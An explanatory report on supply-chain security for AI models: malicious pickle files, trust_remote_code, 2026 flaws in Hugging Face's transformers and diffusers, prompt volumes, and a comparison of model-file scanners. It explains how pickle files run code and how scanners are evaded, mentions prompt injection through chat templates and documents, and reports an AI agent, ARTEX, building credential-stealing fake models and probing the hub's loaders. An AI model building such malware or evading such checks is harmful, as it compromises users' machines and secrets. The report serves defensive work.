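# Securing AI model files, prompts and development pipelines in large organisations

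## What has to be inspected, and how much of it there is

Organisations that use artificial intelligence download trained models made by strangers, build software from public packages, and send text and documents to models run by other companies. Any of this traffic can bring in malicious code or leak confidential data, and a large organisation has far too much of it for people to read, so automatic scanners do most of the checking. Some scanners examine model files, some search source code, and some read prompts (the requests that people and programs send to a model) as they cross the network.

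A trained model is a bundle of files, known as model artifacts. The largest hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The bundle also includes a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model works with, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Some models also come with their own loading code. Whoever writes the template or loading code can influence what happens on the machine that runs it. Opening the weights can also be unsafe, because some formats store them as instructions that run when somebody loads the file.

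### One project, from download to daily use

Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant for its claims staff. The team starts at a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, the best known, where anybody can download models and almost anybody can upload them. At this step the team brings in model artifacts and sends out little besides its own login. The danger is that a stranger may have uploaded a harmful file under an attractive name. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes an uploader who hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of two model files. Only later did the uploader rewrite the files' chat templates so that the model would ask its users to run the program. A team that checked the template on the first day and downloaded the model again a week later could have received a different template.

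Security staff use the word "secret" for any password, key or token that gives access to a system. Someone who steals a trusted publisher's secret can do more damage than a stranger, because they can replace a file that thousands of people already rely on. The publisher is often not the model's maker. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 117,000 downloads for the Chinese company DeepSeek's own copy of its model V4.1-Flash-1017, and 1.38 million for another group's compressed conversion in GGUF, a format people use mainly to run models on their own machines. Nothing suggests that the conversion is harmful, but everyone who downloaded it had to trust the converter as well as DeepSeek.

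Next the team writes a program around the model, using packages (ready-made pieces of code from public registries such as npm) and keeping its own code on a shared platform such as GitHub. If a developer leaves a key in a file, the key is uploaded with the code. The typical threat in incoming code is a compromised supplier, meaning a legitimate package whose maintainer has lost control of it. Netskope, which sells monitoring of cloud and AI traffic, gives the example of Shai-Hulud, a series of attacks that spread malicious npm packages through developers' ordinary work. In Netskope's customer data up to October 2025, 12% of organisations detected staff encountering malware on GitHub in a given month, more than on any other cloud service.

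Coding agents, AI systems that read and change code and run commands for a developer, now do some of this fetching. Hugging Face has counted tens of millions of requests from them, including searches for models and uploads of datasets. When an agent picks the file, no developer sees the publisher's name unless the team has arranged for it.

The code and the model then enter the build pipeline, the automatic steps that test, package and release software, often called CI/CD. The pipeline needs its own secrets to publish anything, and a thief who holds one can alter the product without touching the source code the team reviews. Suppliers with standing access give attackers a similar way in. Netskope describes a case in which the software company Salesforce noticed suspicious requests coming through a connected product from another firm, Gainsight. The requests came from internet addresses outside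 the allowlist, the list of permitted addresses. Salesforce revoked the access tokens and investigated.

Once the assistant is running, the claims staff use it all day, alongside whatever other AI services they like. They send prompts outside the organisation with letters, medical notes or spreadsheets attached. The usual source of harm here is a careless employee trying to finish a task. Netskope found in its July 2026 AI report that 30% of the people using AI at work used only personal apps and another 14% used both personal and company ones. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for confidential data leaving the organisation and blocks, redacts or records it.

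Replies also need inspecting, because if the team connects the assistant to the claims database, its replies can include files that the employee has no right to see. Many organisations make such connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to data and tools, and Netskope saw MCP transactions on remote servers rise by 375% in ten weeks. An outsider can also write instructions into a letter that the assistant will later read, an attack known as prompt injection. *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that of every 10,000 alerts, 8,752 concerned data going out and 924 concerned data returned to someone with no right to it. Another 129 concerned prompt injection and related attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and five concerned malicious code in replies. These counts depend on what the software can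 recognise as well as on what happened.

### What it means for a scanner to work

Four numbers describe any of these inspections. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad. Recall is the share of bad items that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad, so it tells the person reviewing alerts how often to expect a real problem.

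Say the insurance company scans 10,000 model files and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Its scanner has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful files, and it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Of 109 alerts, 9 are real, so precision is about 8%. The general formula, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, is

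precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 100 of the 10,000 files were harmful, the same scanner would have a precision of 48%. A seller who tests a product on a collection where half the files are harmful can therefore report a much higher precision than customers will get.

Tampered model files can be very rare. Düzgün checked every public model repository on Hugging Face for tampered GGUF files and found five, or about 1.5 per million repositories. A scanner with a 1% false-positive rate per repository would have raised some 33,000 false alarms.

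Recall is the hardest of the four to measure in practice. A company can calculate precision by reviewing its alerts and counting the real ones, but to calculate recall it would also need to know how many harmful items the scanner missed, and nobody has checked the items it let through. Measurements of recall therefore come almost entirely from test collections in which every item is already labelled, and their accuracy depends on how closely the collection resembles what attackers really do.

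### How many models, and how much code

The number of public models is well established. The counter on Hugging Face's page stood at 3,192,960 on 28 October 2026, and Düzgün counted 3,273,389 model repositories (folders of files with a recorded history) on 26 November. That is an increase of about 2,800 a day, close to the rate earlier in the year. According to theCUBE Research, the total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. These counts exclude datasets and small hosted applications. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn report, gives about 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories.

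Many of the three million repositories hold variants of the same models. The same account counts more than 170,000 models derived from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of the models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. At the summer count, that 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories.

Hugging Face has to scan everything, because even a harmful model with only 150 downloads has reached about 150 machines. The insurance company only has to inspect what its own staff and agents fetch, perhaps a few hundred repositories a year, so it can examine each one far more closely. Because downloads are so uneven, a thief would gain more from one stolen secret for a popular account than from thousands of uploads under unknown names. Qwen3.8-27B alone showed 7.52 million downloads in October.

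Code arrives in even larger quantities. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of changes) and 1.3 billion merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) on GitHub in the year to 30 September 2026. Only part of this activity relates to AI products. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count of over 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. But AI now writes much of the other code too. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, over 40% of the total and roughly six times the number in March, when their share was 17%. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests for reviewers and scanners to check more than doubled in six months, from a little over 100 million in March to about 270 million in September.

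### How many prompts

No public body counts the prompts that organisations send. The best available figures come from Netskope, whose software sits between its customers' staff and the internet. Its two most recent data sets are below. Weekly figures in the later set are converted to monthly ones where it gives exact numbers.

| Organisation | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | 18,000 a month | about 20,500 a month |
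| Top quarter | over 70,000 a month | at least 83,600 a month |
| Top 1% | over 1.4 million a month | hundreds of thousands a week |

In the earlier data, the typical organisation's volume rose sixfold in a year, from 3,000 prompts a month in October 2024. An organisation that sends 1.4 million a month sends one about every two seconds, day and night.

Netskope attributes most of the growth in the 2026 figures to the spread of agents. Three quarters of the organisations in its data now use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 58% use OpenAI's Codex, up from under 1% each a year earlier. A person sends one prompt per question, but an agent with one instruction may send the model a new request after every file it opens and every command it runs. Much of each request repeats what the agent sent before, so the number of prompts can double without the amount of confidential material doubling.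 Netskope expected the number of prompts per organisation to level off in the second half of 2026, though its previous forecast, that Google's Gemini would overtake ChatGPT among its customers in the first half of the year, did not come true.

Each data set in the table is usable by itself, but the two should not be read as one continuous series. Doing so would suggest that growth has nearly stopped, when the later set triples between June 2025, when it starts at 1,498 prompts a week (about 6,500 a month), and July 2026. For both sets to describe the same organisations, prompts would have had to almost triple between June and October 2025 and then hardly change for nine months. The figures for users fit even worse. The earlier report has 15% of an average organisation's staff using AI apps in a month, and the later one has 34% using them in a *week* as early as mid-2025. Anyone who uses AI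 weekly also uses it monthly, so either the customers or the definitions must have changed.

Netskope's text calls its middle figures averages, but its charts label them medians, the values that half the organisations exceed. The charts are right, because the mean must be higher than 18,000 prompts a month. If 1% of organisations send at least 1.4 million, another 24% send at least 70,000 and another 25% send at least 18,000, the mean is at least about 35,000, even if the bottom half send nothing. Multiplying the median by the number of organisations therefore understates the total. With this distribution, 1,000 organisations send at least 35 million prompts a month, and probably a good deal more.

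The same skew appears among individuals. In Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), the average employee has 36 conversations with AI, but half of employees have 12 or fewer. Conversations average about five prompts, but the longest 5% have 18 or more. The average employee is therefore a poor basis for planning inspection.

Akamai and Netskope both sell security products, and their counts cover their own customers. Netskope describes its sample for 2026 only as "a subset of Netskope customers", and the same report calls a central gateway for AI traffic, a kind of product Netskope sells, "essential". This is a stronger reason to doubt its claims about danger than its prompt counts, since counting prompts takes less judgement than deciding which of them broke a rule. The choice of sample is a more serious problem, because companies that pay for monitoring may be larger than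 most, which would raise the count, or stricter about AI, which would lower it. A count per organisation is also hard to interpret without the number of staff, since 18,000 prompts a month is heavy use for a firm of 100 people but light use for one of 5,000.

These counts probably miss some traffic. Netskope found that 41% of organisations use Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models on local machines, and a prompt to such a model need not cross the network, where monitoring software could detect it. Netskope's MCP figures also leave out connections on the same machine or inside the company's own network. Hugging Face's record of agent traffic covers only requests made through the hub's own Python library and relies on each tool to identify itself. In June 2026, 38% of the requests that carried an agent label came from tools the hub could not identify.

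## How loading a model can run someone else's code

After the insurance company's team downloads a model, a program has to turn the files on disk back into a working object in memory. This step is called deserialization, the reverse of serialization, which turns an object into a file. If the file format stores the weights as instructions, deserializing the model amounts to running a program written by whoever uploaded it.

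### A pickle file is a list of instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format, and PyTorch, the main library for developing models, uses it to save them. A pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for the pickle machine, a simple computer simulated inside Python. The machine works on a stack, a pile of items in which each instruction adds to the top or takes from it. It carries out the instructions in order, with no loops or conditions. When it reaches the instruction to stop, the item on top of the stack is the finished object.

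Most instructions only put plain values on the pile. The risk comes mainly from two kinds of instruction, one that fetches a Python function or class by name and one that calls it. The table shows both in a pickle file for the fraction 3/4, leaving out a few bookkeeping instructions.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push text | Adds the name of a Python module | "fractions" |
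| Push text | Adds the name of a class in that module | "fractions", "Fraction" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both names, imports the class and adds it | the class Fraction |
| Push number | Adds 3 | Fraction, 3 |
| Push number | Adds 4 | Fraction, 3, 4 |
| TUPLE2 | Bundles the top two items | Fraction, (3, 4) |
| REDUCE | Takes the class and the bundle, and calls the one with the other | the fraction 3/4 |
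| STOP | Returns the top item to the user's program | empty |

A saved model uses the same steps on a larger scale. A programmer who writes a Python class can choose the function that rebuilds its objects, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a class for tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. The function that rebuilds a tensor reads its numbers from another file.

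The machine has no list of acceptable names. The example file names Fraction, but another file could name a Python function that deletes a file or passes a command to the operating system, and the machine would call it with whatever arguments the file supplied. The call has all the permissions of the person or server loading the model. On a developer's laptop, that usually includes access to the keys to the company's code and cloud accounts. The lack of loops does not prevent an attack, because one function call can start a complete program. The remaining instructions can then build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

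Instructions that modify existing objects can also be dangerous. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that a file can alter one of Python's lookup tables and then fetch a function through the altered entry, without importing that function by name.

People have warned publicly about loading untrusted pickle files since 2011, but these files are not always easy to recognise. PyTorch can pack pickle instructions inside an ordinary ZIP archive, and a file's extension is only a rough guide to its contents. Pickle is also common outside PyTorch. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes pickle and its relatives, joblib and cloudpickle, as the traditional way of saving models in scikit-learn, a library for conventional statistical models such as those the insurer might use to price policies.

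Keras, another library for building neural networks, lets users add a Lambda layer, a step in the network that runs any Python function they write. Older Keras files, in the HDF5 format, could store the function's code alongside the weights, so rebuilding the model could run it. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) contrasts these files with SavedModel, the default format of the related library TensorFlow, which stores a model as a graph of predefined operations and cannot carry Python code of this kind. Kellas and colleagues say some of those operations could still do damage in particular settings, but they knew of no real attack that had used them.

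### Python files that come with the model

Many models come with their own code for a legitimate reason. A library such as Hugging Face's transformers, which loads and runs mainly text models, already contains the code for common designs. A research group that invents a new design has to supply its own code, or every user would have to write it. The group puts Python files in the repository and names them in the model's configuration file. When a user loads the model, the library downloads these files and runs them.

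Transformers runs code files supplied with a model only if the user has turned on an option called trust_remote_code. The files then run with the user's full permissions, and the library does not confine them.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted the repositories that contain such code. On Hugging Face, 36,697 out of 2,107,935 did, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on the Chinese hub ModelScope, and all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub contained some. A small percentage can still matter a great deal, since the study's example of a model loaded this way is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. The count may be slightly high, because the researchers included any repository with certain file names, even if loading the model didn't require those files.

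Users can read the code before loading a model, but there can be a lot of it. Across all five platforms in the study, the repositories held 128,487 Python files, of which 67,009 could run during loading. Siddiq and colleagues put them through Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, and it flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories. The most common problem it flagged was unsafe deserialization, much of it involving pickle. An honest author can easily introduce such weaknesses, so a flag does not mean that the code is malicious. Scanners designed for model files reported nothing in any of the code that could run during loading.

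Anyone who leaves the option on will also run whatever version of the files they download next, even if the code has changed since they approved it. A user can prevent this by pinning the model to a revision, which means naming the exact version they reviewed so that the library fetches only that one.

### When the safeguard fails

A user who leaves trust_remote_code off relies on the library to block custom code every time. In 2026, researchers found several ways in which Hugging Face's libraries failed to block it.

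Pluto Security disclosed the first on 4 June. CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) traces it to three design decisions that were harmless on their own. Transformers copied every field of a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including internal settings that no outside file should change. One of those settings could name a repository of compiled code that speeds up a model on graphics processors. The library then fetched and ran that code without asking the user or checking who had written it. Anyone who published a model could therefore run a program on the machines of people who had explicitly refused custom code.

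The attack worked only where an optional package for this accelerated code was installed, but many of the servers on which companies run models have it. Hugging Face had fixed the flaw on 3 March, in version 5.3.0, without announcing it. Three months later, people were still downloading vulnerable versions 7 to 8 million times a week, about a quarter of all installations. Pluto dated the flaw to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, but *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. In either case, the remedy is to upgrade to version 5.3.0 or later.

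Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) records a second flaw from the same week, in the code that loads an image-matching model called LightGlue. The library applied the user's refusal to run the publisher's code only to the outer model. For a component nested inside it, the library used the setting in the downloaded configuration file, so the publisher could allow its code to run anyway.

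The July cases concerned diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, with about 7 million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, showed that it checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another. Anything that appeared between the two points, or that the check did not recognise as code, would run. Three numbered vulnerabilities followed from this:

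- CVE-2026-44827: the loader would accept a file with a particular name as custom code, while the check ignored it.
- CVE-2026-45804: the library downloaded the configuration, checked it, and then downloaded the rest of the repository separately. A publisher could change the repository in between.
- CVE-2026-44513: three related cases, in which the code came from a second repository or the model was already on the local disk, and the check either looked in the wrong place or never ran.

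The second is the hardest to exploit, because the gap between the two downloads was about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, too short for an attacker to target a particular company. But a repository with 100,000 first-time downloads a day has more than one starting every second, so a brief change to its files would affect at least one user about one time in three. An attacker who reverses the change at once also leaves little evidence.

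Hugging Face fixed all of these at the end of April, in diffusers 0.38.0, by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zaban and Shani also reported a similar gap in transformers, which affects people who have approved a model's code. In some cases the library could fetch a newer version of that code than the one it had started with, print a warning and run the new version.

Neither CSO Online nor Zaban and Shani report an attack that used these flaws. All of the flaws came to light within a few months, in two libraries from one maker, so treating "off" as a guarantee would be optimistic. Pluto's researchers advise organisations to treat loading a model like running unknown code, whatever the settings. That means loading new models in an isolated container with no access to the machine's passwords and no open route to the internet.

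### Fake models published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 the software security company JFrog found an attack on Hugging Face that relied on a user trusting the code, not on a flaw in the library. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a new account had uploaded a model under the name llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which suggests a small adjusted version of Meta's Llama. The model's configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code.

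The program collected the settings of the server it ran on, where companies often keep passwords and keys, and looked for a token giving access to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would probably not have stopped this, because a server that downloads models needs access to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it.

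Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the attacker's own machine, where it had been made, before reaching any other victim. It published that machine's secrets, including an API key (a password for using a paid service) and a database password. JFrog concluded from this material, with high confidence, that the program was written by ARTEX, an AI agent built for offensive security work and running in this case on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing ARTEX.

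Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. This model had no weights, so scanners had no pickle file to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Loading it with trust_remote_code on would still have run the program, because the library runs a model's Python files before it reads the weights. The user would have seen an error only after the program had finished.

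Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The agent had created nine of the 13 to test how the hub's software loads tokenizers. An agent that can build, test and rewrite a fake model within hours makes it easy to keep trying.

### Restricted loading

The two pickle files in that first fake model would have failed to load on most up-to-date machines. PyTorch has had a restricted loader since 2022 and made it the default in early 2025, with version 2.6. It reads the same instructions as the ordinary pickle loader, but checks each name against an allowlist of functions needed to rebuild weights. If a name isn't on the list, the loader stops before calling it.

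However, legitimate models also use functions outside the allowlist. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them, or 15.4%, contained at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. People had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Users can add functions to the allowlist, but must judge for themselves which are safe.

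Some libraries switch the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading command because its models need functions that the protection blocks. A Flair user who has the newest PyTorch and has never changed a security setting can therefore still load pickle files without restriction.

Adding functions to an allowlist so that more models load can also weaken its protection. Many models in the YOLO family, which detect objects in images, use getattr, a general Python function that looks up any part of an object by name. Adding getattr to the allowlist would let those models load, but it would also give a malicious file a way to reach functions that are not on the list.

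Kellas and colleagues tried to address this with PickleBall, which analyses each library's source code to work out what its models legitimately need. In their test it blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, well ahead of PyTorch's loader. YOLO remained a problem, with 36 of 51 models rejected. Qin and colleagues later re-examined the 84 malicious files and found that one was harmless. This barely changes the result, but it shows that even specialists can misjudge a pickle file.

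### Safetensors

Hugging Face went further in 2022 with safetensors, a format that contains no instructions at all. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), the file begins with a short prefix giving the length of the header. The header lists each tensor's name, shape and position in the file in plain text, and everything after it is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory. No part of the file can name a function, so a malicious author can't use it to run code unless the loader itself has a bug.

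Safetensors covers only the weights. A program also needs instructions for using them, which come from a library or from Python files in the repository. A model can therefore have safe weights and a dangerous configuration. Safetensors would not have protected against the second fake model in November, which had no weights, or the flaws in transformers and diffusers, which involved other files.

Repositories often keep their old pickle files after adding safetensors versions, to support users with older software. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month in early 2025. Which file a user loads depends on their program, and someone who copies an old loading command may still open the pickle file.

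### How much pickle is left

In the latest measurement, Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Publishers included NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, whose most popular pickle model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories. Their study counted repositories of any age, while the later one counted only new ones, so the difference between the two figures does not show that pickle use collapsed within a year. A model from 2021 that people still use every day appears only in the first count. It is reasonable to conclude that developers of new models have largely stopped using pickle, while many older pickle models remain in use. Both studies leave out repositories with few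 downloads, which make up most of the hub.

Developers still use pickle partly out of habit, because PyTorch's ordinary save command produces it. Pickle can also store almost any Python object, which is convenient for models that contain more than arrays of numbers, and converting an existing model to another format sometimes fails.

Speed also affects the choice between pickle and safetensors. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared them on 11 models. Safetensors was 1.24 to 1.87 times faster to read for all 11, but pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times faster to write for files of about a gigabyte or more. Pickle's faster writes help teams training large models, because they save their progress often and seldom read it back. People who download the finished model benefit more from safetensors' faster reads.

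An organisation that needs an older model can load its pickle file once in an isolated container, save the weights as safetensors, and give staff only the new copy. This works if a library the organisation already trusts contains the code for the model's design. Otherwise, somebody still has to read the model's Python files.

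## How model file scanners work, and what they miss

Pickle instructions include the names of the Python functions they will call, so a program can learn a lot about a pickle file without loading it. Most model scanners read the instructions as data, list these names and judge the file by them. Other tools load the file on an isolated machine and record what it does, or compare its instructions statistically with those of known good and bad files.

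### Lists of forbidden functions

PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, and ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, rely mainly on a denylist. Each scanner unpacks the model file if it is an archive, finds the pickle instructions and lists every function and class they import. If a name is on the denylist, the scanner reports a dangerous import. PickleScan also keeps a list of names known to be harmless, so it can warn about names on neither list.

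A denylist misses any dangerous function its maintainers did not think to include. Python and its common machine learning packages contain many functions that can run a command or open a connection. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 malicious files, it missed nine. Five of these called functions that were not on the list, three loaded the harmful part from elsewhere while running, and one contained an early stop instruction, where ModelScan stopped reading.

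Adding function names to a scanner's denylist causes more false alarms, because a name does not show what the function is being used for. Qin and colleagues found one model that used getattr, a lookup function common in YOLO models, to fetch an ordinary part of the network, and another that used it to look up a training setting. A denylist scanner gives both models the same warning it would give an attack.

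Their own scanner, DITTO, is designed to check how a file uses each function. It follows the file's instructions step by step but replaces each risky call with a placeholder. A language model then assesses whether the steps leading to each placeholder fit the normal rebuilding of a model. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious one and raised about seven false alarms. PickleScan flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it could read. DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. This did not work in preliminary tests, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

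### Lists of permitted functions

Fickling extracts the imported names in much the same way, but it checks them against an allowlist and flags every file that uses a name outside it. The security firm Trail of Bits announced an allowlist for machine learning in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*. Functions on the list must not be able to run code, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further Python objects, or start another deserialization. Trail of Bits compiled the list from 3,000 files in popular Hugging Face repositories. In the firm's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones.

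In Qin and colleagues' test, by contrast, Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless files it could read. The two tests probably used different lists. Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits little beyond basic Python types such as sets, while Trail of Bits tested the list it had built for machine learning, which users have to switch on. An organisation that runs Fickling with the default settings may therefore find that it flags nearly every file.

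### PickleBall

A single allowlist has to suit every library. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues published in August 2025, creates a separate allowlist for each one. A library's source code largely determines what its models can contain, so a model file should need only the functions used to rebuild those contents.

The user gives PickleBall the source code and the name of the class that the library returns when it loads a model. PickleBall puts that class in a queue and processes the queue as follows:

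1. If a class has its own function for rebuilding objects, PickleBall permits files to import and call that function. It adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
2. If a class has no such function, PickleBall permits files to import the class. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of all its attributes to the queue.
3. PickleBall moves on to the next class until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process always ends.

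This produces a policy with two lists, one of names a file may import and a shorter one of functions it may call. For sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, the first list had 1,087 entries and the second had 61, but the models tested used only five and two of them, respectively.

When a model is loaded, PickleBall replaces Python's usual pickle loader and checks each instruction against the policy. If a name is missing from the import list, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in for the object and continues loading. It stops the program only if something later tries to use the stand-in. This matters because many files contain leftovers from training, such as optimiser settings, that aren't needed to run the model.

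Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 336 files. The 252 harmless ones came from 16 libraries, and each had at least 100 downloads a month. Of the 84 malicious ones, earlier studies had found 82 on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past existing scanners. PickleBall blocked every malicious file and loaded 201 of the harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted loader. PickleBall loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries, and 17 of 18 from Flair, where PyTorch's loader accepted none. It rejected most of the YOLO models because their files refer to the same components by inconsistent names.

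PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to create a policy, and a library needs a new one only when its code changes. Checking a file against the policy added less than half a millisecond to the median loading time. The main weakness in principle is that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall but did not rule one out.

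In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) object that PickleBall is too hard to set up. It needs a code-analysis framework and a separate policy for every library, and somebody has to keep those policies current. The complaint is reasonable, since Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. An organisation that uses three or four libraries could probably manage this work, but a hub serving thousands could not.

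Their other objections are weaker. They say a poisoned library would lead PickleBall to approve the attacker's functions, but anyone who has installed a poisoned library is already running the attacker's code. They also list PickleBall's average time as 14,000.42 milliseconds per file. That is the sum of Kellas and colleagues' two medians, 14 seconds to create a policy and 0.42 milliseconds to apply it, so the comparison counts the time to create a policy for every file, even though this is done only once per library.

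### Classifiers trained on file features

SafePickle, the alternative that Ohayon and colleagues propose, needs no list of functions. It counts how often each type of pickle instruction appears in a file and turns the counts into shares:

*fᵢ* = *nᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* *nⱼ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of times instruction *i* appears, and the sum is over all the instructions in the file. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses these shares to label the file harmless or malicious. The best version was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

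The researchers trained and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. It caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test portion and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. They summarise this as an F1 score of 90%, against 63% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

However, the two scores are not comparable. From the published rates, SafePickle's 90% appears to be the average of its F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, while the scanners' scores cover only malicious files. On the scanners' measure, SafePickle would score about 82%, still well ahead of them.

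SafePickle's advantage disappears on unfamiliar data. When it was trained on its own dataset and tested on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. The paper reports an F1 of 81%, ahead of PickleBall's 76% but behind PickleScan's 87% in the same table. The 81% is also hard to reconcile with the detection and false-alarm rates, which imply an F1 of about 59%.

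SafePickle caught all nine unusually packaged files that the team had rebuilt from earlier research on evading scanners. No one has tested whether an attacker could shape a file's instruction counts to look normal. The classifier also does not name a suspicious function, so a reviewer has little evidence for deciding whether a warning is real.

### Running the file in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated machine where a file can run without reaching anything valuable. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) used one to look for malicious models. Their tool, which later studies call ModelTracer, loads a model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. The tool flags models that start a program, open a network connection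 or change a file's permissions, and a person then reviews the record.

ModelTracer found 14 malicious models out of 12,793, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026). *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that 84% of the models ModelTracer flagged were false alarms. Loading even a harmless model can generate thousands of system calls, and ModelTracer could not separate the model's calls from those made by PyTorch or the machine itself.

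Ali and Case designed ModelShield to make that distinction. It labels each call to the machine learning library, then carries the label over to every system call that results, including those from any new programs the model starts. It compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern matches only if the model reads a password file, connects to an outside address and sends data over that connection, so reading the file alone does not trigger a warning. ModelShield also runs the model on a made-up input, because some harmful code runs only when somebody uses the model.

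A sandbox can only report what happens during the test, so it will miss code that runs only with a particular input, on a later date or on a different operating system. It also has to run the suspicious file, which a user can't safely do on an ordinary laptop. For that reason, Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison.

### Different results on the same files

PickleBall's collection has become the common test for these tools. The table combines results from Kellas and colleagues, Ali and Case, and Ohayon and colleagues, whose copy of the collection differed by a few files.

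| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan | Denylist | 94% | 6% |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 89% | 6% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 2% | 100% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist | 100% | 38% |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 100% | 20% |
| ModelTracer | Sandbox | 52% | 0% |
| ModelShield | Sandbox | 56% | 0% |
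| SafePickle, trained on other files | Classifier | 93% | 39% |

The results in Fickling's row come from Ali and Case, who found that the scanner could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. Ohayon and colleagues ran it on nearly the same files and found that it caught 88% of the malicious ones and flagged 43% of the harmless ones. They also report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file, whereas the other two teams each found that it flagged 16 out of 252. The version, the settings and the treatment of failed scans can evidently affect results more than the scanner's design does, so an organisation should test a scanner in the configuration it will use.

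The sandboxes perform better than the table suggests. Ali and Case examined the 37 malicious files that ModelShield missed and found that 23 ran without doing any harm, 16 of which only printed a message. Another four were defective or lacked a file they needed, and one was the harmless file that Qin and colleagues also identified. Excluding these 28 from the full set leaves 56 files capable of harm. ModelShield caught 47 of them, or 52 once the researchers had installed some missing packages. The last four were written for Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux.

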